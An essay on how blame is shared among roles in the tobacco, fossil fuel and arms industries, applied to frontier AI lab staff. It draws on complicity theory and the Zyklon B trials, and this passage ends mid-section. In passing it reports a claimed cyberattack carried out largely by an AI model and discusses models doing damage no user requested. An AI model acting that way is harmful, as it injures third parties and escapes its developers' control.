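# How blame is divided among roles in the tobacco, fossil fuel and arms industries, and whether the division fits AI labs

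## The industries, the roles and the question about AI labs

A company that sells a dangerous product may employ thousands of people, and few observers blame the chemist, the advertising manager and the chief executive equally. Philosophers and courts have long asked how to divide blame among such people. They have worked out grounds for blaming some more than others, often in cases from the tobacco, fossil fuel and arms industries. Some people now ask whether the same grounds apply inside frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

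### An exchange about tobacco and AI labs

Two commenters on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI, put the question sharply in 2025. They were replying to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The essay urged people to state their fears about AI bluntly, and the comments turned from the danger to the people creating it.

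Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, started that turn with a comment whose heading begins *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*. He wanted people to morally stigmatize everyone who leads, works for, funds or lobbies for the companies trying to build human-level AI, including those who work on safety.

Drake Thomas, who works on making models more powerful at Anthropic, thought this unhelpful. He placed most lab employees somewhere between unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying their best. He wrote that working at an AI lab takes less failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though the lab's effects could be much worse. He based this on what the employees believe, since someone who does not expect the work to do terrible harm usually breaks no moral rule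 merely by taking the job. Thomas preferred to blame particular acts, such as a company going back on a commitment or a person shading the truth to stay in favour. He thought his own job reduced the risk of human extinction on balance, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at around 25%.

Miller called this special pleading by an insider. He replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could kill about 8 billion. He argued that lab workers think well of themselves mainly because society has spent decades stigmatising tobacco and has not yet stigmatised AI. He added that ordinary workers' excuses, such as following orders or not knowing about the harm, fit lab staff badly, because most of them have heard the arguments about extinction and their own chief executives have acknowledged the risk. He conceded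 that a few of them might be reducing the risk.

Thomas then conceded that a typical lab job has worse expected consequences than a typical tobacco job, and that a person who shared Miller's beliefs and took the lab job anyway would show the worse character. But he would not judge people by a death toll they do not believe in. He suggested, for example, that people who spread communism in the late nineteenth century were not unusually evil.

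The disagreement is therefore narrower than the opening remarks suggest. Both men think an AI lab could do more harm than a cigarette company, but they differ over how much the employee's own beliefs count. Miller's two numbers can't be compared without a probability, because one is a yearly count of actual deaths and the other is the number of people who could die, which is the world's whole population. His point about warnings is better because it doesn't depend on the death toll. But an employee can hear an argument without being persuaded by it, and a lab employee has to assess a forecast, while a tobacco employee today can look up the mortality statistics.

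Another commenter objected to Thomas on different grounds, writing that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam bears some responsibility for cleaning up, even if they never knew. Thomas accepted that critics could reasonably accuse lab staff of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and thought this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them. But he disputed the word "evil", which implies that the employees intend the bad outcome.

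### Causing harm, deserving blame and answering in law

Much of the confusion in such arguments comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story, retold in *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek*, about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. One meaning is having the duties that come with a position, which Hart called role-responsibility. Another is simply having caused something.

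Suppose a ship's captain gets drunk and steers onto the rocks. He is causally responsible because his steering wrecked the ship. He is also culpable, meaning that he deserves blame, because he chose to drink while passengers depended on him. He is liable if a court punishes him or makes him pay. If a passenger had instead drugged his coffee, the captain would still be causally responsible but not culpable. The shipowner may be liable without being culpable. Even an owner who did nothing wrong may have to compensate the families, because the law commonly makes employers answer for what their employees do at work.

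Miller's figure of 8 billion is a claim about causation, while Thomas's defence of his colleagues is about culpability, and an argument can succeed on one question but fail on the other.

Culpability comes in degrees, which depend on what a person did, knew and intended. Two of the lower degrees, recklessness and negligence, matter a lot for AI. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence means failing to notice or guard against a risk when a reasonable person would have. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug to an allergic patient because she neglected to ask about allergies. Negligence can lead to a civil claim for damages, but criminal law punishes it more rarely, and often only when it is very serious, or "gross".

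Under these definitions, a lab employee who has never thought about extinction is at worst negligent, while one who finds it plausible and carries on is knowingly running a risk, and is reckless unless something justifies it. Thomas, with his 25%, cannot plead ignorance and does not try to. He has to argue that the work is justified because it lowers the overall danger, and whether that defence holds depends on facts about AI that nobody has yet established. It would be perverse if employees concluded that they should avoid thinking about the subject, which is presumably why Thomas's critics put such weight on wilful ignorance.

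### Principals, accomplices and the five roles

Most employees of a harmful company contribute to what somebody else does. The principal is the person or organisation that commits the wrong, and an accomplice is someone who helps. If one man robs a bank while his friend waits in the getaway car, the robber is the principal and the driver is an accomplice. Helping in this way is called complicity. Philosophers grade it partly by how much the help mattered and how far the accomplice shared the principal's aims.

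Who counts as the principal depends on the product. When a cigarette company lies about cancer, the company is the principal and its staff are possible accomplices. When an army shells a village, the army is the principal and the arms manufacturer is at most an accomplice, so the manufacturer's engineers are one step further removed. An AI lab could be in either position. If a criminal uses its model to break into a hospital's computers, the lab resembles the arms manufacturer. If the model does damage that no user asked for, the lab is closer to the cigarette company, because no criminal user is there to be the principal.

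Five roles recur in the older industries, and each has a rough equivalent at an AI lab.

- The company scientist studies what the product does and may be the first to learn that it is dangerous; the nearest lab job is that of a researcher who tests what a new model can do.
- The engineer designs the product or makes it work better, as a lab's capabilities staff do when they make its models more powerful.
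- The marketer persuades people to buy and to think well of the company, which at a lab is the work of product marketing and communications.
- The lawyer advises the company and defends it in court, and a lab's in-house and outside counsel do the same.
- The lobbyist tries to influence legislation, usually from what a lab would call its policy or government affairs team.

A person's job title alone is a weak guide to how much blame they deserve. When a US federal judge found in 2006 that the big cigarette companies had defrauded the public, she criticised their lawyers as well. Engineers also differ in what they can be blamed for. One LessWrong commenter suggested Midgley and Edward Teller as precedents for lab staff. Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, insisted it was safe despite evidence to the contrary. Teller, in the commenter's view, was simply fascinated by the technical problem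 of building larger hydrogen bombs. Midgley's fault would be refusing to look at evidence, and Teller's would be not caring how his work was used. Thomas has named a more flattering model for himself, Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project. Thomas sees Rotblat's virtue as noticing when his original reasons for working on something no longer held.

Labs also employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the lab's own models. People disagree about whether the older industries had anyone comparable. In comments posted under the name geoffreymiller, Miller says he thinks much of this work is "safety-washing", well-paid public relations that does nothing to slow the company down. That would make safety staff a kind of marketer. A commenter who works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, replied to Miller's plea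 by saying they do the job because they take the risk seriously. An employee like that has more in common with the engineer who keeps a chemical plant from exploding. The two descriptions could fit different people at the same lab, or both could fit one person whose sincere work the company advertises.

### How each product does harm

Tobacco is the simplest case. WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) puts its yearly death toll at more than 7 million, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. Miller's 8 million falls between that count and an older one of 8.7 million, which UN News' *WHO hails Mauritius, Netherlands for tobacco control measures but global risks remain* reported. The more relevant figure for blame may be in WHO's *Tobacco factsheet* (2025), which reports that tobacco kills up to half of the users who do not quit. These people use the product as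 its makers intend, and no level of exposure is safe, so a manufacturer cannot blame the deaths on careless customers.

People need the heat, light and movement that fossil fuels provide, but burning the fuels also releases carbon dioxide and soot, which do harm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, put the rise in global surface temperature at about 1.1°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with fossil fuels as the largest cause. Air pollution kills sooner than warming does. The World Health Organization attributed 4.2 million premature deaths in 2019 to outdoor air pollution, though that total includes dust, farming and wood smoke, and estimates of the fossil share vary widely. The same fuels also ran hospitals, brought in harvests and heated homes, so an oil engineer can point to a large benefit, which a cigarette designer cannot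 do.

Weapons are designed to do harm, and that harm is sometimes justified. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants, and most people think a country under invasion may defend itself. But the same rifle can also be used in a massacre. A single death toll for the arms industry would combine killings in legitimate defense with war crimes, so it could not measure wrongdoing as the tobacco figure roughly does. Blame in the arms industry depends heavily on who the buyer was and what the seller knew.

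AI models fit none of these patterns neatly. Developers intend them to be useful, as fuel is, and the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. Where the harm comes from misuse, the labs resemble arms dealers, although most of their customers want help with ordinary work. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) considers companies whose civilian AI is likely to end up in armed conflict. It holds them responsible for what they could reasonably foresee, and proposes three technically feasible actions that can reduce or even eliminate their moral responsibility. That seems a sensible standard for known kinds of misuse. It is less helpful for malfunction, where the worry is about behaviour that the developer failed to foresee.

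The comparison favours the labs in one respect. Smoking is inherently harmful, so a tobacco company can do little about the deaths except sell less. An AI lab could in principle remove the danger and keep the product. If so, a lab's safety staff have a defence that no one at a cigarette company ever had. Miller's side doubts that labs can do this for superintelligence, at least on their current schedule.

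### Documented and speculative harm

A documented harm is one that has occurred and that somebody has traced to a product or practice. Lung cancer from smoking is the standard example. A speculative harm is one that has not occurred but that people forecast from argument or early evidence. It may still be quite probable.

Some of AI's harms are documented and others are speculative. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's claim that it had thwarted what it called the first documented case of a large cyberattack that AI carried out mostly by itself. Human extinction, the harm at the centre of the LessWrong argument, remains speculative, and several participants thought this difference was decisive. When the discussion turned to Adolf Eichmann, the OpenAI alignment worker objected that Eichmann had killed millions "in the real world—not in some hypothetical future one". Another participant said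 that everyone agrees hurting children is wrong, but people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and expected stigma to have little effect on those who don't believe it does.

These are fair objections to the comparison with Eichmann, but they are weaker against the comparison with industries. People at oil companies had to decide what to do about global warming when it was still a forecast and had not yet been measured. When a harm is speculative, people can reasonably be less confident that it will happen, but this does not excuse someone who had good evidence for the forecast and suppressed it.

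The labs' public record also looks least like tobacco's on suppression, since some of their leaders publicly warn of the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI, and called for regulation. Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered: "No one. Honestly, no one." According to CBS News, some in Silicon Valley suspect him of exaggerating the risks to help his business, which he denies. If he is sincere, his warnings make it harder to accuse him of hiding the danger, but they also make it easier to argue that he knew about it.

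## How philosophers grade a contributor's blame

Most employees of a harmful company add only a little to the harm. Philosophers generally accept that such people can still deserve blame, but they disagree about why. Some blame them for joining a wrongful project, while others consider how much each person's act contributed to the wrong. The disagreement matters most for people in the middle of large organisations, who participate fully but individually change very little.

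### Whether an accomplice must make a difference

The firebombing of Dresden in 1945 is a standard hard case. Hundreds of bombers took part, and the firestorm would have been much the same if any one pilot had been ill that day. If people deserve blame only for the difference they make, each pilot deserves almost none.

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, tried to close this gap in *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age* (2000). Collins and de Haan quote his central principle in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (2021). People are accountable for what others do if they intentionally participate in the wrong, and they are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes. People participate intentionally when they do their part of what they take to be a collective project and the others have roughly the same project in mind.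 Under this principle, each Dresden pilot is accountable for the fire because each intentionally participated in the bombing.

Under Kutz's principle, participants do not answer for a colleague who does something outside any plausible version of the shared goal, or for consequences that nobody in the group could reasonably have expected. He also accepts that accountability comes in degrees, for example when some participants did not know how harmful the project was. Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, even if their own act has no effect. In *Complicity*, Salomone-Sehr (2024) roughly equates complicity with taking part with others in carrying out a wrongful plan.

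John Gardner, an Oxford legal philosopher, took the opposite view in *Complicity and Causality* (2007). He held that an accomplice must contribute causally to the harm, but does so by affecting the actions of the principal, who carries it out. Suppose someone posts a map to a killer and it never arrives. On Gardner's view, the sender may deserve blame for trying to help, but is not an accomplice to the killing.

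Kutz's principle looks better suited to big companies, but it depends heavily on how one describes the shared project. Collins and de Haan report the observation that members of large companies generally just intend to earn a pay cheque. A payroll clerk at a cigarette company intentionally helps to run a business, but it is much less clear that he intentionally takes part in a fraud he has never heard of. The same problem arises at an AI lab, where nearly everyone would agree that the shared project is to build very capable models, but few would accept "build something that may kill everyone" as a description of it. Much of the LessWrong argument between Miller and Thomas could be restated as a dispute over which description is fair.

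Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher at the Australian National University, wrote *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Like Gardner, they require a causal contribution, but their test still holds the pilots responsible. They ask whether an act *might* have made the difference, judged by what the person could reasonably have expected beforehand. Suppose four marksmen in a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment. No single shot was decisive, but any of them would have been if the other three rifles had jammed, so Lepora and Goodin call each shot "potentially essential". This test is broad, because a great many acts would matter in some scenario. Lepora and Goodin therefore have to say how likely the scenario must be, and they answer by grading contributions instead of setting a cutoff.

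### Wanting the wrong and merely helping it

Catholic moral theologians drew an older distinction. A person cooperates *formally* in a wrong by helping and intending it, and *materially* by helping without intending it. In the stock example, a servant holds a ladder while his master climbs through a window to commit a crime. If the servant wants the crime to succeed, his cooperation is formal and always wrong. If he only wants to keep his job, his cooperation is material, and may be permissible if holding ladders is not wrong in itself and his reason is strong enough. The closer his help comes to the crime, the stronger the reason must be. Barrera, in *Corporate Complicity in Economic Wrongdoing or in Collective Harms*, applies the doctrine to business and regards legitimate material cooperation as essential for working out a firm's responsibility when it facilitates other people's wrongs.

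The distinction gives odd results unless one specifies which wrong is at issue. Hardly anyone at a cigarette company wants customers to get lung cancer, so nearly everyone there, including the chief executive, cooperates only materially in the deaths. But an executive who would be delighted to learn that cigarettes were harmless may still intend to deceive the public about them, in which case he cooperates formally in the deception.

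Lepora and Goodin think that knowledge is enough to make someone complicit. (Courts have split on the same question.) In Lepora and Goodin's account a person is complicit if three things hold:

- The contribution was neither involuntary nor accidental.
- The person knew that they were contributing, or was culpably ignorant of it.
- The person knew that the other party was doing wrong, or was culpably ignorant of that.

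They accuse Kutz of failing to distinguish participating from contributing. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. An outside supplier can likewise contribute to a wrongful project without joining it, and Kutz's principle does not obviously apply to such a person.

People at the other end of the scale do too much to count as merely complicit. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists a getaway driver, ordinarily called an accomplice, as a co-principal because he adopts the gang's plan as his own and carries out part of it. Lepora and Goodin's précis, *On complicity and compromise*, holds that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the wrong. The summary also counts consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime, knowing the regime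 will use it to track innocent people. It treats a researcher who merely improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor who may or may not deserve blame.

Gregory Mellema sorts contributors into three categories by the kind of help they give. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026) illustrates these categories with a murder. If Red sells Pat the gun that Pat uses to kill Zed, Red *enables* the harm by supplying a key ingredient. If Red tells Pat where to find Zed, Red *facilitates* the harm by making it more likely. If Red cheers Pat on, Red *condones* it, though Lepora and Goodin would count the cheering as complicity only if it could affect what Pat does. According to two philosophers whom Krieger discusses, selling Pat a baseball cap to wear that day would be none of these, because the cap is incidental to the killing. Much routine office work at a harmful company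 is more like selling the cap than selling the gun.

Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, also maintains that an accomplice's contributing act is always blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as blameworthy only *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against a person but other considerations may outweigh it. Their main case is the refugee camps set up after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The militias that had carried out the genocide ran the camps and diverted aid, and the aid agencies knew or should have known this. Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were complicit in the militias' use of refugees as human shields, but were still right to give medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic. Their view seems better than Mellema's, which blames contributors even when they had good enough reasons. Thomas's defence of his job at Anthropic also depends on the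 idea that good enough reasons can justify contributing.

### Lepora and Goodin's formula

When they introduce their formula, Lepora and Goodin describe pro tanto blame as a "function of" four things: the badness of the principal's wrong, the contributor's responsibility for the contributing act, the extent of the contribution, and the extent to which the contributor shares the principal's purpose. That wording leaves open how the four combine. The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the combination as arithmetic:

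**blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)**

Lepora and Goodin's prose supports two features of this equation: a person with no responsibility gets no blame, and a person can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, use the same factors as a list of questions, without multiplying them. The choice of factors is therefore better supported than the way the equation combines them.

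*Badness* measures how bad the act is, not how guilty the person who did it is. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam deserves more blame. This is why Lepora and Goodin tie a contributor's blame to how bad the wrong is rather than to the principal's guilt.

*Responsibility* depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew about the contribution and knew that the principal was doing wrong. If any of these is missing entirely, responsibility is zero. Culpable ignorance, such as refusing to read a memo, counts as knowledge. But Lepora and Goodin add that people aren't at fault for not knowing what they couldn't have found out.

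*Contribution* has more parts. *Centrality* is the share of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contributor's act is necessary. If a cover-up could succeed by three routes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and needs a certain chemist's help only on the last, the centrality of that help is 0.2. *Proximity* is greater, and the act counts for more, when fewer chance events and other people's choices lie between the act and the wrong. *Reversibility* matters because an early act can lock in everything that follows. *Planning role* separates people who help to make the plan from people who follow it. Lepora and Goodin also consider how far the contributor adapts to what the others are doing, and timing, since condoning today's wrong can encourage tomorrow's.

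*Shared purpose* covers how much of the wrongdoer's aim the contributor shares, how strongly, and whether that aim actually guides what the contributor does.

These scores are invented to show how the equation works. A cigarette company runs a campaign denying that smoking causes cancer, and the campaign's badness is scored at 10. Responsibility and contribution are each scored from 0 to 1.

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
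|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who processes invoices | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Toxicologist who reports honestly inside the firm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Executive who designs the campaign | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 | 9.0 |

The executive's 9.0 is the sum of 5.4 for contribution (0.9 × 10 × 0.6) and 3.6 for purpose (0.9 × 4).

Changing one number at a time shows what causes the gaps between the scores. If the clerk learns everything the toxicologist knows, his responsibility rises to 0.8 but his score rises only to 0.4. If the executive loses all enthusiasm for the campaign but designs it anyway, he still scores 5.4. If he keeps his enthusiasm but contributes no more than the toxicologist does, he scores 4.5. If the toxicologist comes to share the executive's purpose, her score rises from 0.8 to 4.0, although she does nothing different.

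The toxicologist and the executive both know about the harm, so knowledge explains almost none of the difference in their blame. The same reasoning applies to Miller's complaint that lab staff have heard the arguments about extinction. If he is right, they all meet the threshold for responsibility, but this does not show that they are equally to blame, which also depends on what each of them contributes and wants.

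### Problems with the arithmetic

Multiplying makes sense when a factor is zero, because someone forced to act at gunpoint should get no blame, however large their contribution. It makes much less sense for other values, because nobody knows whether a contribution of 0.3 is three times as large as one of 0.1 or merely larger.

This can change who gets more blame. Suppose a salesman has a responsibility of 0.4 and a contribution of 0.3, while a chemist has 0.9 and 0.1, and neither shares the company's purpose. With badness at 10, the salesman scores 1.2 and the chemist 0.9. If we replace each contribution with its square root, which keeps contributions in the same order and is no more arbitrary than the original scale, the salesman scores about 2.2 and the chemist about 2.8, so the chemist now gets more blame. The clerk, the toxicologist and the executive keep their order under this kind of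 change, because at each step up the table no factor falls and at least two rise, but their ranking was obvious without an equation. The arithmetic would be most useful when one person is higher on one factor and lower on another, but it is least reliable in those cases because the ranking can depend on the choice of scale.

The equation also treats purpose wrongly, because badness multiplies the contribution but not the shared purpose, so purpose counts for relatively less as the wrong gets worse. If the badness rises from 10 to 1,000, the executive gets 540 points for his contribution and still only 3.6 for wanting the campaign to succeed. For a wrong as bad as human extinction, an employee who wanted it would score barely higher than one who dreaded it and did the same work. One repair is to score purpose from 0 to 1 and multiply both terms by badness. An executive with a purpose of 0.4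 would then still score 9.0 in the original example, and his purpose would keep its share of the total as the wrong got worse. Even so, the equation risks counting the same fact twice, since helping to plan a wrong raises the contribution score and is also good evidence of sharing its purpose.

The equation also gives a high score to a powerless enthusiast, such as a retired cigarette salesman who knows the truth and applauds the denial campaign from home, with no effect. With a responsibility of 0.9, a contribution of 0 and a purpose of 4, he scores 3.6, more than four times the toxicologist's score. Lepora and Goodin would not accept this, because they hold that an act which could never have any effect is not complicity. Applying the equation only to people who have made some contribution would avoid this result, but the salesman would then go from no complicity to a score slightly above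 3.6 as soon as he did the campaign a trivial favour. It seems more sensible to judge him separately, since his attitude is worse than the toxicologist's but his conduct has done less harm.

A better case for the executive's place at the top might be that he is a co-principal with the company, since if he designs and runs the deception, his acts arguably constitute the fraud. He would then not belong in the table, because Lepora and Goodin reserve their formula for people who contribute to somebody else's wrong.

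The formula still works well as a checklist of what to consider, though much less well as a way to calculate blame. The abstract of Lepora and Goodin's book presents it as a "decision heuristic", and the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* called the framework "a bit clunky" but helpful to people thinking through a predicament.

People in all these industries say that someone else would have done the job if they had refused. The excuse has some force, because a contributor whom the company could easily replace has lower centrality. If the company would have found another chemist in nine scenarios out of ten, the chemist's help is necessary in only one of the ten. But centrality does not fall to zero, and the excuse does not change the contributor's responsibility or shared purpose. In Krieger's example, Red remains complicit even if Pat could have bought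 a gun from someone else, because Pat used Red's gun. If everyone could rely on the excuse at once, all four marksmen would go free, so it cannot excuse everyone. The excuse is also a prediction, usually made by someone whose salary is at stake.

### What a job title settles

Lepora and Goodin compare two scientists who work on a nuclear bomb. One helps form the plan to build it, and the other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Either could be called a "weapons physicist", and both are complicit, but they have different planning roles and quite possibly different purposes. A job title is therefore evidence of what a person probably knew and did, but it doesn't settle any of the four factors.

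Stanbury and colleagues consider a doctor at a fertility clinic that advertises unproven extra treatments and whose board urges doctors to use them routinely. The doctor has no say in the marketing. But most of these treatments require a doctor, so one who offers them contributes significantly to the wrong and can hardly claim not to have noticed the advertising. Another doctor there, who has the same title and knows about the treatments but never offers them and keeps quiet, has a weaker connection to the wrong, which Stanbury and colleagues call acquiescence rather than complicity.

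A job can also create duties. Every strong swimmer on a beach may be to blame for ignoring a drowning woman, but the lifeguard on duty is more to blame because rescuing people is the lifeguard's job. Lepora and Goodin treat such a duty as increasing blame, but the equation has no separate term for it. The omission matters for anyone employed to look for danger, including the toxicologist and a lab's safety staff. If the toxicologist had found the cancer risk and kept it to herself, her score for contribution might not capture what was wrong with her silence. The best-known claim that a role can also reduce blame is about lawyers.

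### Blame for what colleagues do

The accounts so far blame each person for their own contribution. Collins and de Haan ask when a member of a group is also to blame for what the other members do. They distinguish the *scope* of blame (what a person is to blame for) from its *degree* (how much they are to blame). In some groups, each member is to blame only for a separate portion of the harm. In others the portions overlap, so two people are to blame for something only one of them did. At the extreme, every member is to blame for all of the harm, which Collins and de Haan take to be Kutz's view.

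They think Kutz applies the extreme too widely. In one example, two people join a mob that is looting a street. One slips into shops that others have broken into, while the other runs ahead shouting that the street is ripe for looting. Kutz would give both the same scope, but the second person has drawn others in and should answer for more of what they do. In another example, three siblings set out to protect the youngest from a bully, and the eldest beats up the bully, though the other two had no idea this might happen. Kutz does allow the looters and the siblings to differ in degree, which narrows the objection, but it still seems right that the two siblings should not have to answer for the beating.

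Collins and de Haan propose that scope widens the more the members share intentions, influence each other, and all know about those intentions and that influence. Influence includes any that a person could reasonably have used but didn't. An executive who could have stopped the denial campaign therefore answers for much of what the marketing department did, while a clerk whom the company kept ignorant of the campaign answers for little beyond his own work. Collins and de Haan observe that many large corporations try to keep junior employees ignorant of harmful ends, which shrinks those employees' scope. By the same reasoning, at a lab where staff at every level debate the dangers and can influence decisions, more of them share in the blame if the lab does something wrong.

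The scope of a person's blame does not by itself determine its degree. Someone who contributes to a genocide may answer only for their own part in it and still be to blame to an extremely high degree. Collins and de Haan suggest that the group's harm sets a range of blame and each individual's conduct determines where they fall within it. In their example, which uses admittedly invented numbers, a wallet theft might carry between 1 and 20 units of blame and a genocide between 2,000 and 3,000, so the least blameworthy contributor to the genocide is still far more to blame than the most blameworthy thief. This accounts for the gravity of the wrong better than the Lepora and Goodin equation does, but a minimum of 2,000 looks harsh for a contributor who barely knew what was going on.

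### Complicity without culpability

In *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, a dissertation on responsibility for climate change, Hormio (2017) separates complicity from blame more sharply than Mellema does. She treats complicity as a form of liability that need not involve culpability, using "liability" in the moral sense of being answerable, not the legal sense. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus is complicit in climate change as one of many people who burn fuel, but may deserve little or no blame. Sometimes the only fitting response is what philosophers call agent-regret, the feeling of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and can't regard the death as a bystander would.

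This lets us say that a junior employee of an oil company or an AI lab is involved in what the company does, and owes some response to it, without calling them wicked. It also resembles the commenter's point about people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam. Hormio demands more of people in key positions, and argues that corporations that spread misleading information about climate science have taken on extra obligations to cut emissions and compensate for the harm. An ordinary employee may owe a more modest response. Stanbury and colleagues suggest that a complicit doctor could challenge the clinic, reduce their part in the practice, or at least say openly what they are doing and why while raising their concerns. They think this choice helps determine whether the doctor is ultimately to blame.

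## How courts judge suppliers: cases from poison gas and arms

Lepora and Goodin can place a supplier anywhere on a scale of blame, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit, so it needs a rule about what the supplier must have known or wanted. Courts have chosen different rules. Several of the leading cases concern people who sold gas, chemicals or guns to others who used them to kill.

### Knowledge, purpose and substantial help

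A servant who holds the ladder for his master's crime only to keep his job knows about the crime but does not intend it. A court could convict him if it requires only knowledge, but not if it requires purpose, meaning that he wanted the crime to succeed.

The supplier's help must also be substantial, which depends on what he did, not what he thought. Selling a killer his gun probably meets this requirement, but selling him a baseball cap does not, even if the shopkeeper knows he plans to kill someone.

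International law has not settled on one test for what a person must know or intend to be guilty of aiding a crime. In 2013 the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld a 50-year sentence on Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for aiding and planning crimes by rebels in Sierra Leone. They held that knowledge was enough for aiding. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, instead refers to help given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers still disagree about whether this requires wanting the crime itself or only wanting to help.

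Dutch and German courts also use a concept called conditional intent. Roughly, a person has it if they saw a real chance that the harm would happen and accepted that chance. It resembles recklessness but counts as a form of intent, so it can support a conviction for a very serious crime. A seller who sincerely trusted that the harm would not happen does not have conditional intent.

### Zyklon B in Hamburg

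Zyklon B was a pesticide, made almost entirely of prussic acid and ordinarily used during the war to kill lice. Bruno Tesch owned Tesch and Stabenow, the Hamburg firm with the exclusive right to supply it east of the Elbe. The firm took the orders, and the manufacturer shipped the gas directly to customers, including the German army and the SS, which ran the concentration camps.

In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) records the charge that they supplied gas used to exterminate Allied nationals in the camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used." The prosecution therefore had to prove that the men knew how the gas would be used, but not that any of them wanted prisoners to die.

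Three army officers decided the case, with a judge advocate to advise them on the law. He told them they had to be sure that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that the gas came from this firm, and that the accused knew what it was for. The law report gives their verdicts without reasons, so his summing-up is the best evidence of their reasoning.

The evidence against Tesch came from his own employees. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders. According to the report, the leaders told Tesch that burying Jews after shooting them was becoming unhygienic and that they proposed to use prussic acid. Tesch suggested gassing people in a closed space, as one did with vermin, and offered to train the SS. But Anna Uenzelmann, a stenographer, said Tesch had come back from Berlin and told her that the gas was being used on human beings.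 She said he had seemed as horrified as she was.

Sehm's account was that Tesch helped to plan the killing, in which case Lepora and Goodin would presumably call him a co-principal. Uenzelmann's was that he was appalled to learn of it but went on selling. Tesch denied everything. The charge covered both accounts, so the officers did not have to choose between them.

Nobody presented evidence of a conversation or a document showing that Weinbacher knew. The prosecutor argued that he must have known whatever Tesch knew, because he ran the firm for about 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, and could read all the books and reports. In a statement held by The National Archives in Britain, Tesch said that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher. The prosecutor said that Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons of gas a month by early 1944. The judge advocate told the officers that the prosecution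 relied less on direct evidence than on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". The officers sentenced both men to death, and the British authorities carried out the sentences.

The evidence against Weinbacher looks weak for a case that ended in his hanging. His lawyer argued that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so even a million murders would not have stood out in the sales figures. The judge advocate himself asked whether a man who earned commission on profits would constantly watch one of the firm's less profitable activities.

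Drosihn, a zoologist, spent much of the year travelling to inspect delousing chambers, including some in concentration camps. He told the court he had seen things there that were contrary to human dignity, and had said so to Tesch. He denied knowing about the gassing or the size of the deliveries to Auschwitz. The prosecutor replied that the other two men must have confided in him to some extent.

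The judge advocate, however, asked the officers whether Drosihn had been able to influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. He advised them that if Drosihn had not, he could not be guilty, whatever he knew. The officers acquitted him. They may have believed that he was ignorant, or that he knew but was powerless, since either finding was enough under the judge advocate's advice.

Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), an educational project on the history of one of the camps, states that Drosihn taught courses for the SS and the army. At the trial, he denied ever instructing the SS. If he did teach them, he was less of a bystander than the verdict suggests, because showing the SS how to handle prussic acid would have helped them. But the charge concerned the supply of gas, and nobody proved that he had any influence over sales. He later returned to the firm as a partner.

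Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that Sehm and another employee were free, although by their own account they had known about the gassing from what they read. Sehm had even made a note of it, then burned the note the next day on a friend's advice. He may well deserve blame for his silence. But Sehm kept the accounts, whereas Weinbacher could make contracts in the firm's name and confirmed the orders himself, so Weinbacher contributed much more. Tesch's lawyer argued unsuccessfully that his client was replaceable because the SS would have achieved its aims without him.

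### The managers of IG Farben

Two years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg heard a case involving the same gas and was much more reluctant to infer knowledge. IG Farben, then Germany's largest chemical company, owned 42.5% of Degesch, which controlled the Zyklon B business. Three of IG Farben's managers, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hörlein and Carl Wurster, sat on Degesch's supervisory committee.

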